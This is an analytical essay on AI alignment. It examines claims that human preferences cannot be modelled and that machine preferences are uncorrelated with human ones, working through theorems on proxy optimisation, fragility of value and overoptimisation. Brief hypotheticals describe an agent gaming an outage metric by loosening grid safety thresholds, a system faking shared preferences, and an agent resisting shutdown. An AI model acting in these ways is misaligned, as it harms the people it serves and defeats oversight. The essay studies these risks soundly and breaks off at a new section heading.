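# Whether human preferences are too complicated for machines to model, and whether machine preferences are independent of human ones

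## The two claims and the terms they use

AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want. Its researchers disagree about whether very capable systems would be disastrous by default, and much of the pessimistic case depends on two claims about preferences. The modelling claim is that human preferences are too complicated for a machine to model or approximate. The independence claim is that a machine's own preferences would be largely uncorrelated with human preferences. Writers often conflate both claims with the extreme-value result, a set of theorems showing that strong optimisation of an incomplete objective drives whatever the objective omits to extreme values.

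The theorems assume an objective that is already wrong and derive the consequences. They do not establish that a machine couldn't have learned a better objective, or that a machine's own wants would be unrelated to ours, which are two separate claims. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) breaks the usual argument into steps: attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, a misspecified goal gives an agent reasons to take the environment apart for resources, and enough of that kills everyone. Only the first step concerns modelling, and no step depends on how well the machine's preferences correlate with human ones overall.

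### Preferences, utility, proxies and correlation

A preference is a ranking of outcomes, where an outcome can be as small as a drink or as large as a whole future. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, says in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that he avoids the word "values" because it makes people think of moral dilemmas, whereas he also wants the machine to get ordinary choices right, such as which pizza to bring.

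A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone likes better. It can represent any preferences that obey certain consistency rules; the best-known proof is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, from 1944. The zero point and the scale are arbitrary, so *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) puts all the numbers between 0 and 1.

Describing preferences with numbers loses information. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. A utility function assigns a number to each but doesn't record that she wants one because of the other. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and doubt that people can always put the things they care about on one scale.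 Still, most of the arguments on either side use the language of utility.

Nobody can observe a utility function directly. Economists infer one from choices, and since people slip up, machine-learning researchers usually assume that the choices are noisy. In the commonest model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it out, the probability that a person makes choice $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

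where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility the person can expect from the choice and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random. With two options worth 0.9 and 0.4 and $\beta = 4$, the person takes the better one about 88% of the time.

A proxy is an objective that stands in for what people want, usually because it is easier to state or measure. It may be a hand-written rule or a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score outputs as people would. Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software and whose proxy includes the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent can improve its score by loosening the safety thresholds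 that trigger them. In the paper, "optimisation pressure" means how much weight the agent gives the proxy relative to staying close to harmless default behaviour.

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers move together. If people score outcome $i$ at $h_i$ and a machine scores it at $m_i$, with averages $\bar h$ and $\bar m$, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

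The correlation $r$ is 1 when the two lists have a perfect increasing linear relation, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they have a perfect decreasing one. Utility scales are arbitrary, so it is useful that stretching or shifting either scale does not change $r$. Changing the list of outcomes, however, can change $r$ a great deal, so "uncorrelated with human preferences" has no definite meaning until the outcomes are specified.

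### Four readings of the modelling claim

The mildest reading of the first claim is that nobody can write human preferences down by hand, and few people in the dispute contest it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a good reason for this: most values are implicit, so people rely on them without noticing and cannot list them for a programmer. Midas, for example, wished for gold without specifying that he also wanted to be able to eat. But the difficulty of writing preferences down is little evidence of what a machine could learn. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long made the pessimistic case, noted in a 2017 research agenda that directly programming a rule to identify cats in images is implausibly hard, yet a system can learn to identify them (quoted in Barnett, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, 2023).

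Inferring preferences from behaviour is also difficult because the same action can fit different preferences. De Font-Reaulx describes Ben, who picks a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. The problem is starker in the noisy-choice formula, where replacing $U$ by $-U$ and $\beta$ by $-\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. Someone who competently pursues one set of goals is then indistinguishable from someone who systematically bungles the opposite set.

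Prediction is a separate matter. A machine might forecast that Ben will reach for the same can next week without knowing whether he likes anchovies. It might also need to predict a preference that no behaviour has revealed. De Font-Reaulx would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so a machine would have to work this out from other things it knew about him. Read as a claim about prediction, the first claim says that a machine cannot do this because human preferences are too jumbled to extrapolate. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is false, since people make such forecasts about strangers with great confidence.

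On the most demanding reading, machines can predict human preferences, but prediction is not enough. A model of those preferences could be right about almost everything and still be dangerous to give to a powerful optimiser, because a strong search tends to find the few outcomes that the model overrates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has long argued that value is fragile in this way. One of his examples is a future that lacks only our dislike of boredom and so repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that people leave out whole components when they write values down from memory, whereas a trained network makes small errors. Image generators, for example, very rarely forget the nose. She adds that nobody knows how close is close enough. Marklund and colleagues side with the pessimists and offer a theorem that they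 apply to both learned and hand-written objectives. Grace and Marklund and colleagues could both be right, because she is discussing the errors a network typically makes and they are discussing the errors a very capable agent would end up exploiting.

### Three readings of the independence claim

One version of the claim concerns a utility function drawn at random from all those a mind could have. Tarsney makes this precise by requiring a distribution that treats all outcomes alike (swapping the scores of two outcomes changes no probabilities), excludes no region of possible functions, and gives probability zero to agents that are indifferent between everything. The correlation between a utility function drawn this way and human preferences is exactly zero on average. With 100 outcomes, the standard deviation of that correlation is about 0.1, so even a correlation of 0.5 would be extremely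 unlikely.

Tarsney uses the random draw to represent ignorance of an agent's goals. It isn't a forecast, because a company that trains a model doesn't draw the model's goals at random. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary separately. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Orthogonality*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a mind does not come to value kindness merely by being clever enough to understand it. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't predict how often training produces each kind either.

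The version that matters more in practice compares one trained agent's preferences with people's over a broad list of outcomes. The training data matters here because, as Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and pick up concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early. This makes it more likely that those concepts end up structuring what the models want. He also finds it quite plausible that the motivations of current systems would look strange to us if we really understood them, so he is not claiming that the correlation between human and machine preferences must be high.

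Finally, the preferences might match over ordinary outcomes and differ only at the extremes. Yudkowsky and Soares defend something like this in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*. They answer that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and they cite Russell's remark that an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Carlsmith accepts the worry for systems that pursue long-term outcomes and optimise them extremely hard. He thinks people should build systems that safely follow instructions instead, and that such systems can tolerate more error.

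### Knowing what people want and wanting it

An accurate model of human preferences is a set of beliefs, and a machine can hold those beliefs without acting on them. MIRI's agenda gives the example of people who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives. Similarly, a good con artist predicts what his victims want better than their friends do, but he wants their money. In his case the modelling claim is false and the independence claim is roughly true. A dog is the opposite case. It likes warmth, food and company, much as its owner does, but has little or no model of its owner's preferences.

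Barnett's essay and the comments on it show how easily the two claims are confused. Barnett claimed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could identify good outcomes when asked, about as well as an average person, and that programmers could in future use such answers as an explicit function for a machine to maximise. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down", and that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. Another participant objected that everyone agrees a superintelligence could make such predictions, and that the dispute was about the weaker systems that come first.

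So Yudkowsky rejects the prediction reading, at least for superintelligence, and a test in which a model forecasts human judgments well doesn't contradict his view. Such a test also gives little evidence about independence, because a system could give the same answer to a moral question whether it shares the human preference or merely knows it. Another commenter reasonably asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 was only predicting. Choices that require the system to give something up are better evidence than its answers to a questionnaire, though a system that is pretending to share human preferences could fake those too.

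### A machine that is right about 99 outcomes out of 100

Suppose people score 100 outcomes 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. A machine gives 99 of them the same scores as people do, but it gives 1.00 to the outcome people like least, which they score 0.00.

By most measures, the machine's preferences agree very well with people's. The correlation is 7.8375 / 8.3325, or about 0.94, and the machine ranks 4,851 of the 4,950 possible pairs of outcomes (98%) the way people do. But if it can bring about any outcome, it picks the one people rank lowest.

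How much harm the error does depends on how hard the machine optimises. Suppose it picks at random from its own favourites, and vary how many favourites it picks from:

| The machine picks at random from | Average human score of the result |
|---|---|
| all 100 outcomes | 0.495 |
| its top 50 | 0.735 |
| its top 10 | 0.855 |
| its top 5 | 0.780 |
| its top 2 | 0.495 |
| its top 1 | 0.000 |

Moderate optimisation does much better than a random pick, but stronger optimisation reverses the gains, and at full strength none are left. Among the ten outcomes the machine ranks highest, the correlation between its scores and human scores is about −0.45. One bad outcome accounts for all of the negative correlation, and the scores for the other nine match exactly. Among the ten outcomes that people rank highest, the correlation is 1. "Extreme outcomes" therefore has to mean those at the top of the machine's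 ranking, since those are the ones it would bring about.

The example applies to both claims. If the machine's scores are its model of human preferences, it has predicted those preferences successfully, but the model is still unfit for hard optimisation. If the scores are the machine's own preferences, they are not independent of human ones across outcomes, but the machine's first choice is still a disaster. A low correlation doesn't guarantee a bad choice either. If a machine shared people's favourite outcome and its other 99 scores were shuffled, the correlation would average about 0.03, but the machine would still pick what people most wanted.

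The example assumes that the machine overrates a bad outcome and can bring it about. If the machine had overrated a middling outcome instead, it would have chosen that one, and if the bad outcome had been out of reach, it would have chosen the best one. Only evidence can settle whether real machines' errors are concentrated among the outcomes they rank highest, and whether the machines can bring those outcomes about.

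### What each reading predicts

Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often treat a model's bad behaviour as evidence that the problem is hard without treating good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. Stating in advance what would count as evidence for each side helps guard against this. Grace does so for her own doubts. If small differences in values are harmless, she expects that someone who heard only a system's intentions could not guess whether it was an AI or a human.

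| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling: nobody can write preferences down by hand | Hand-written objectives keep missing things that people care about | A written objective that people still endorse in situations its authors never considered |
| Modelling: behaviour does not reveal preferences | Rival accounts of what a person wants fit all the behaviour equally well, however much data there is | A method that recovers known preferences with no built-in assumptions about how people err |
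| Modelling: machines cannot predict preferences | Forecasts fail on unfamiliar cases, and more data or larger models barely help | Machines that forecast people's judgments on new cases about as well as other people do |
| Modelling: no approximation survives hard optimisation | As optimisation of a learned model gets stronger, people's real satisfaction rises and then falls | Satisfaction that keeps rising, or levels off, under the strongest optimisation available |
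| Independence across all possible agents | Nothing about a trained system, unless training resembles a random draw; if it does, correlations cluster around zero | For the claim about training: systems that regularly end up far closer to human preferences than a random draw would |
| Independence across outcomes for one trained agent | A correlation near zero over a broad list of outcomes, including ones nobody trained the system on | A clearly positive correlation over such a list, in costly choices as well as in answers |
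| Independence only among extreme outcomes | High agreement on everyday outcomes that breaks down among the system's own top choices as its options widen | Top choices from very large sets of options that people go on rating highly |

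## Theorems about agents that optimise an incomplete objective

Fragility of value is the thesis that strongly optimising a slightly wrong version of human values yields a future of almost no value. The idea goes back at least to 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for it in *Value is Fragile* by removing one component of human values at a time. He described a future without boredom and another in which the designer forgets consciousness and nobody experiences anything.

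The two examples don't establish how large an error has to be before it ruins everything, or which kinds of error do. Russell stated the idea more mathematically in 2014, in the remark that Yudkowsky and Soares cite and that AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, reproduces on its website. He considers an objective that depends on only $k$ of the $n$ variables that describe the world. A system optimising it will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those variables.

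The qualifier "often" is needed because an omitted variable is at risk when it competes with something the objective includes, and not every omitted variable does. Suppose a delivery company tells a scheduling program to minimise delivery times, and the objective includes neither the drivers' rest nor the colour of the vans. Rest takes up hours that could be spent delivering, so the program cuts it to the legal minimum. Repainting the vans wouldn't speed up deliveries, so the program leaves their colour alone.

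### How researchers rate Russell's argument

AI Impacts has summarised this argument for researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and asked what they think of it. In the 2023 wave, 41% called the problem it describes very important, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. About 57% thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI, up from 33% in the 2016 wave, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). But most respondents in 2023 did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

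A survey like this shows that the worry is mainstream, but it can't show that the argument is sound, because a respondent might tick "very important" after checking the logic or simply because badly chosen objectives cause trouble in ordinary software. The answers are also sensitive to wording. In the 2024 wave, published in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation only by 2098, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

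### Features that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model of when omitted variables go to extremes and when that does harm, which Russell's remark leaves open. A list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ describes the world, with one number for each feature that people care about. Human utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A cost function $C(s)$ does too, and a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, so past a certain point nobody can have more of one feature without giving up some of another. Each feature also has a lower bound $b_i$.

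The designer can't list every feature of the world that people care about, so the agent receives a proxy that depends on only some of them. The agent then moves the world through feasible states towards the one that scores highest on the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles at some state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. If the agent stopped while an omitted feature was still above its lower bound, it could lower that feature slightly without changing the proxy score. This would free resources, because higher values of any feature use more of them. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes would raise the score, so the agent had not reached the maximum.

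That proof doesn't use human utility, so we can't infer from the theorem whether the final state is bad. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a case where it is fine. Utility is $x + 2y$, the constraint is $x + y \le 5$, and the proxy is $y$ alone. The agent drives $x$ to its minimum, and a well-informed human would do the same, because a unit of $y$ counts the same toward the limit of 5 as a unit of $x$ but adds twice as much utility.

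To get from "minimal" to "bad", Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. For every utility level $u$, it applies to the set of states that the cost function allows and that people rate at $u$ or higher, ignoring the lower bounds for now. The set must include its own boundary, and it must be impossible to move forever in any direction without leaving it. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.

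They then prove that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is dangerous in this sense: for any utility level, however low, and any omitted feature, there is a threshold such that, if the feature's lower bound is below it, optimising the proxy eventually brings human utility down to that level and keeps it there.

Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the extra utility it brings per unit of extra cost:

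$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

If utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one per feature, and each feature's cost always rises by at least some minimum rate, then it is enough that sensitivity never rises and approaches zero as the feature grows. Such diminishing returns are common in ordinary life, where a tenth helping of something is worth less than the first.

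Their own illustration is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best arrangement scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, the agent ends up with about 7.07 on each of those and nothing on the other two, for a total of 14.1. (The floor of zero matters, because with a squared cost a negative feature gets cheaper as it rises, contrary to the model's own assumption.)

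### How far an omitted feature can fall

Neth works through an even simpler example, which shows how much depends on the lower bounds and on where the world starts. People care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and true utility is $x + y$. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$. Neither feature can go below zero, and the resource constraint is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best feasible state has $x = y = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ and a utility of 6.64. The proxy is highest at $y = 0$ and $x = \log_2 19 \approx 4.25$, where the utility is 4.25.

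Now start the world at $(3, 3)$, where utility is 6. Suppose the agent first uses up the spare resources and then begins to trade beauty for happiness:

| Beauty $y$ | Highest happiness $x$ the constraint allows | True utility $x + y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 (if the floor were lower) | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 (if the floor were lower) | 4.32 | −5.68 |

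Utility rises from 6 to 6.58 while there are resources to spare, then falls, leaving people 1.75 worse off than they started. The trades get worse as they go on, until the agent gives up the last unit of beauty for less than 0.08 units of happiness. It makes this trade because its objective counts any gain in $x$ and ignores any loss of $y$.

If the world starts at $(2, 2)$ instead, utility begins at 4. The agent ends in the same corner, where utility is 4.25, so people are slightly better off. The proxy, the agent and human preferences are the same as before, but this starting point is poor enough that even a lopsided use of the spare resources improves on it.

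The example satisfies compactness in both cases, which is the basis of Neth's first objection. Compactness is too weak to guarantee harm, because the theorem built on it only establishes that optimisation would be disastrous if some lower bound were low enough. The bottom rows of the table show that with a floor of −1 the agent would also have done harm from $(2, 2)$. The losses are limited when the floor is zero, but they grow without limit as the floor is lowered.

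His other objection is that compactness is too strong. It excludes every utility function with a lower bound, since a low enough $u$ would admit every state the cost function allows, and that set is unbounded. But people can surely suffer from a bad proxy even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Applying an S-shaped function to $x + y$, so that utility stays between 0 and 1, violates compactness without changing which states people prefer. The agent still goes to the corner, and people who started at $(3, 3)$ still end up worse off.

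Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state that is best for people, some omitted feature is above its minimum. If this condition holds, the agent can't end at a best state, because it drives all omitted features to their minimum. Happiness and beauty satisfy the condition from either starting point, because the best state has 3.32 of each.

Actual Balance is a stricter condition. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds at $(3, 3)$, because no feasible state without beauty scores above 4.25, but it fails at $(2, 2)$.

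Neth's conditions also assume less about the utility function. Compactness can fail when the utility scale changes, even if the ranking of states stays the same. Actual Balance, however, depends only on that ranking, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. So someone who doubts that human values fit on a numerical scale, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, can still accept Neth's argument.

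This generality makes the argument depend almost entirely on whether the actual world satisfies Actual Balance, because once the omitted features are at their minimum, the harmful conclusion follows from that condition in a single step. Neth defends the condition with cases such as a university department that maximises its publication count. The department might gain something by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all. This seems right for research, but whether it holds for a given AI system depends on which features its objective omits and how far the system can reduce them.

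### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the agent from changing any omitted feature. The designer can then use a proxy equal to human utility with those features fixed at their current values, so every gain on the proxy is a gain in human utility. But the agent would have to hold constant many features that nobody has managed to list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard to do robustly.

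The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy as the world changes. This fails if the agent can waste resources, because it might destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain on the proxy before anyone reacts. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch the agent off immediately. The theorem therefore assumes an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted feature only when it uses the freed resources. With such an agent, a proxy made of the features with the highest sensitivity guarantees improvement close to the current state. People can then measure again, choose new features and repeat, if the agent works slowly enough for them to keep up.

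Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive features, and all other features stay fixed, the world converges on a state that is best for people. For example, with happiness and beauty at $(4, 2)$, beauty is more sensitive because a small increase in it takes fewer resources than the same increase in happiness, so the agent would shift resources back towards beauty.

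Neth's objection to this is hard to answer. To find the most sensitive feature, people have to measure every feature and know how much each contributes to utility. If they could do that, they wouldn't have needed a proxy. He suggests a more modest approach, in which people use the best proxy available, stop when they see signs that things are getting worse, and then look for a better one. They only have to be able to tell whether life is getting better or worse. This approach won't necessarily reach the best state, and it can still fail when harm arrives late, when something else causes the decline, or when the agent resists being switched off.

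He also considers whether an agent could skip the proxy and just obey the usual consistency rules, since preferences that obey them already amount to a utility function. But a perfectly coherent agent could still want everyone dead, because the rules don't restrict what it values.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Unlike the proxies discussed so far, a network trained on a great deal of human judgment might omit no features and still be wrong in places. Grace thinks this case is much less worrying. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study it in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their scenario, researchers train an agent until its value function passes a test of similarity to the human one, then deploy it to optimise the world with ever greater power. They ask whether a function could pass the test and still be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimisation reduces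 expected human value to the lowest possible level. The definition is demanding because this must happen for every way of optimising that meets their conditions.

They give three versions of the test. The simplest one concerns a world with finitely many states, where the test limits the share of states on which agent and human disagree. If people regard no state as perfect (a score of 1), a catastrophic function can pass the test whenever it permits even one disagreement. The example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches:

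| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states. All four start out equally likely. Optimisation multiplies each state's chance by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the value the agent gives that state and $k$ is the agent's optimising power, and the chances are then rescaled to add up to 1. The chance of a crash rises from 25% at $k = 0$ to about 70% at $k = 10$ and over 99% at $k = 50$. A junction with 20 two-way switches has more than a million settings, so the test would need to rule out even one error in a million.

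If people do regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic function has to be wrong about more states, because it must underrate every perfect one as well as overrate a terrible one. Otherwise a perfect state would tie for first place, and at least one way of optimising would end up there. If 10 out of 100 states are perfect, it takes 11 errors. This result is somewhat reassuring, but it depends partly on the strict definition, under which a function that leads only half of all optimisers to disaster doesn't count as catastrophic.

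In the continuous version, the world is a cube with one dimension for each degree of freedom. The test limits how often the agent and the human may disagree by more than a given tolerance at randomly sampled states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic value function can always pass, however strict the limits. They take the human value function and add a spike at its worst state, raising the score there to the maximum. If the spike is thin enough, it occupies too little of the cube for the function to fail the test.

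Even if real value functions change too smoothly for thin spikes, random sampling can still miss a spike when the world has many dimensions. Suppose the spike has to extend at least a tenth of the cube's width to either side in every dimension. With one dimension, it covers 20% of the states, and random sampling finds it almost immediately. With ten dimensions, it covers $0.2^{10}$ of them, or about one in ten million.

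The last version is closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The agent's value rises with every feature that people care about, though it may weigh the features differently than people do. The agent is therefore guaranteed to end on the frontier, where nobody can increase one feature without reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind leads to the worst point on that frontier. For instance, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to zero.

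A proxy that includes everything people care about can still be catastrophic, but in a world with strongly diminishing returns its weights have to be badly off. In Neth's example, an agent that maximises $19x + y$ includes both happiness and beauty, but it goes to the same corner as the agent that ignores beauty, and utility falls to 4.25. An agent that maximises $2x + y$ stops at about $(3.74, 2.74)$, where utility is 6.47 instead of the best possible 6.64. Doubling a weight lowers utility by less than 3% here, because each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty.

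These are all proofs that harmful functions exist. Cross and colleagues say so, and they describe the spiked function as "not particularly natural". Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the functions that training produces. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which would make odd spikes less likely. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make any given function as likely or as unlikely as one wants. The theorems therefore don't establish how often training produces a harmful function, only that such a function can pass a test of average agreement.

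Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimisation, for example with quantilisers, which choose at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best. The machine in the earlier 100-outcome example did this when it picked from its ten highest-ranked outcomes. A quantiliser that draws from the top 10% makes any outcome at most ten times as likely as it would be under a random pick, so a disaster with a 1% chance can't become more than 10% likely. This works better when disasters are rare to begin with. At the railway junction, the top half consists of the best state and the crash, so a quantiliser drawing from that half could still pick the crash.

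### When an approximation is good enough

There is also a reassuring theorem, and its proof takes one line. Suppose the proxy $\hat U$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from true utility $U$ for any outcome the agent can bring about. Let $s^*$ be the outcome that is best for people and $\hat s$ the one the agent chooses. Then

$$U(\hat s) \ge \hat U(\hat s) - \varepsilon \ge \hat U(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

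The middle step holds because the agent prefers $\hat s$. People lose at most $2\varepsilon$, however powerful the agent is. On a scale from 0 to 1, they lose at most 0.1 if the proxy is accurate to within 0.05 everywhere. The bound also holds under uncertainty, because averaging over possible outcomes can't increase the error.

This is consistent with the results about spikes, because the test in the continuous world allows errors of any size in a small share of states, whereas the $2\varepsilon$ bound requires the error to be small in every state. At the railway junction the largest error is 1, so the bound is useless there.

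The proof needs less than it assumes. It requires only that the agent not overrate its chosen outcome or underrate the best outcome by more than $\varepsilon$. The agent could underrate almost everything else by a wide margin without doing any harm. For a designer, avoiding badly overrated outcomes within the agent's reach therefore matters much more than average accuracy. No finite set of tests can rule out such outcomes without further assumptions about how quickly the error can change from one outcome to the next.

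Between an error bound that holds everywhere and a deliberately placed spike lies the more realistic case of scattered, random errors. Suppose true utility and the proxy score both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), jointly, with correlation $r$. An agent looks at 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest proxy score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies 3.24 standard deviations above the average, and the expected true utility of the agent's choice is $r$ times that:

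| Correlation between proxy and utility | Expected true utility of the choice, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 0 | 0 |

Even a mediocre proxy helps a lot under these assumptions. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, using it to pick the best of 1,000 options is about as useful as picking the best of 12 with perfect judgment. Searching more options keeps helping, although the gains get smaller. Value isn't fragile in this setting, and a machine's choices would be better than chance if its preferences had any positive correlation with human ones.

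This reassurance depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. They are far more common when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose an option's proxy score is its true utility plus an independent error, and the chance that the error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1. The correlation between proxy and utility is still about 0.76. With normal errors and that correlation, the option with the highest proxy score would have a true utility of about 2.45 among 1,000 options and about 3.7 among a million. With these heavy-tailed errors, the corresponding utilities are roughly 0.4 and 0.04.

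This is because the largest of a million such errors is typically above 100, while the best true utility among a million options is below 5. The winning option is almost always the one with the largest error, and since that error is unrelated to the option's quality, the agent's choice gets closer to a random pick as the search widens. Kwa and colleagues (2024), cited by Cross and colleagues, studied this problem in language models trained on human feedback. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while being no more useful than at the start, even if its developers penalise it for straying from its original behaviour.

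Heavy-tailed random errors can make optimisation useless, but they don't make the outcome worse than average. The outcome gets worse than average if the overrated options are also bad, as in the railway example, or if high scores use up something people need, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Which pattern real reward models follow is an empirical question, which the experiments on overoptimisation address.

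### Whether fragility would set people against one another

Carlsmith raises an awkward consequence of the fragility thesis, since people's values also differ from one another's. If small differences in values ruin the outcome under hard optimisation, a future that one person optimised to the limit should look almost worthless to most other people, and humans would have reason to fear each other's values as well as a machine's.

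Formally, the theorems apply to people too, because nothing in them refers to machines. Neth notes that a feature in the model could be one person's well-being. Someone who wants only his own well-being then has an incomplete proxy for the group's utility, and if he could optimise without opposition, he would drive everyone else's well-being to its minimum. This prediction is believable because dictators have come close to doing this.

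But most people who disagree about values still care about many of the same things and weigh them differently. In Neth's example, one person maximises $2x + y$ and another $x + 2y$. Each would rate the other's ideal world at about 90% of his own, which is a real loss but hardly a worthless future. The loss would be larger if returns did not diminish, and it could be total if one of them cared about something the other was indifferent to, such as the suffering of animals.

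A defender of fragility can fairly reply that people disagree about weights, while a machine might lack whole components, and that nobody has ever had the power to optimise the whole future. But if human disagreements are survivable, value isn't fragile in every direction, and people could also survive a machine whose errors resembled the differences between them. If those disagreements aren't survivable, the danger comes largely from anyone having that much power without opposition, and making the machine's values more human would not remove it. Either way, the argument needs evidence about how machines' values differ from people's, which the theorems don't provide.

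### What the theorems assume and leave unproved

| Result | What it assumes about the proxy | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted features fall to their minimum | It omits at least one feature, rises with each one it includes, and never changes | That the minimum is bad, or how soon the agent gets there |
| Utility can fall without limit | The same | That compactness holds and that real lower bounds are low enough |
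| People end up worse off than today | The same | That the world satisfies Actual Balance |
| Catastrophic functions can pass a similarity test | It agrees with people on most states, or includes every feature with unknown weights | That training would ever produce one |
| The loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ | It is within $\varepsilon$ of true utility for every outcome in reach | That any training method achieves this |
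| A correlated proxy gives good choices | Proxy scores and utility jointly follow a bell curve | That real errors do, especially among the top-scoring options |

Even the harshest of these results concerns low utility, not extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* uses the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the stronger hypothesis that almost any goal, if an agent pursues it to the extreme, leads to human extinction. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. It argues that a model would have to be much more complicated than the existing ones to test it, and that current methods may therefore be unable to settle the matter. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, extinction could appear only as a very low lower bound set by hand.

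Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, without proving it, the mildest reading of the modelling claim, that nobody can write down everything people care about. None of these models involves the stronger reading, that machines cannot predict human preferences. The theorems do support a conditional version of the most demanding reading, namely that a learned model is unsafe under unlimited optimisation if it badly overrates even a few reachable outcomes, but they don't show that learned models have such errors.

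These theorems don't support the independence claim, because the proxies in them can be close to human preferences. Suppose human utility is the sum of ten features that vary independently and by the same amount, and the proxy contains nine of them. The correlation between the proxy and human utility is then $\sqrt{9/10}$, or about 0.95. An agent that optimises this proxy can still drive the tenth feature to its minimum, which would kill people if they need that feature to survive.

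## Theory on how complex human preferences are and whether behaviour reveals them

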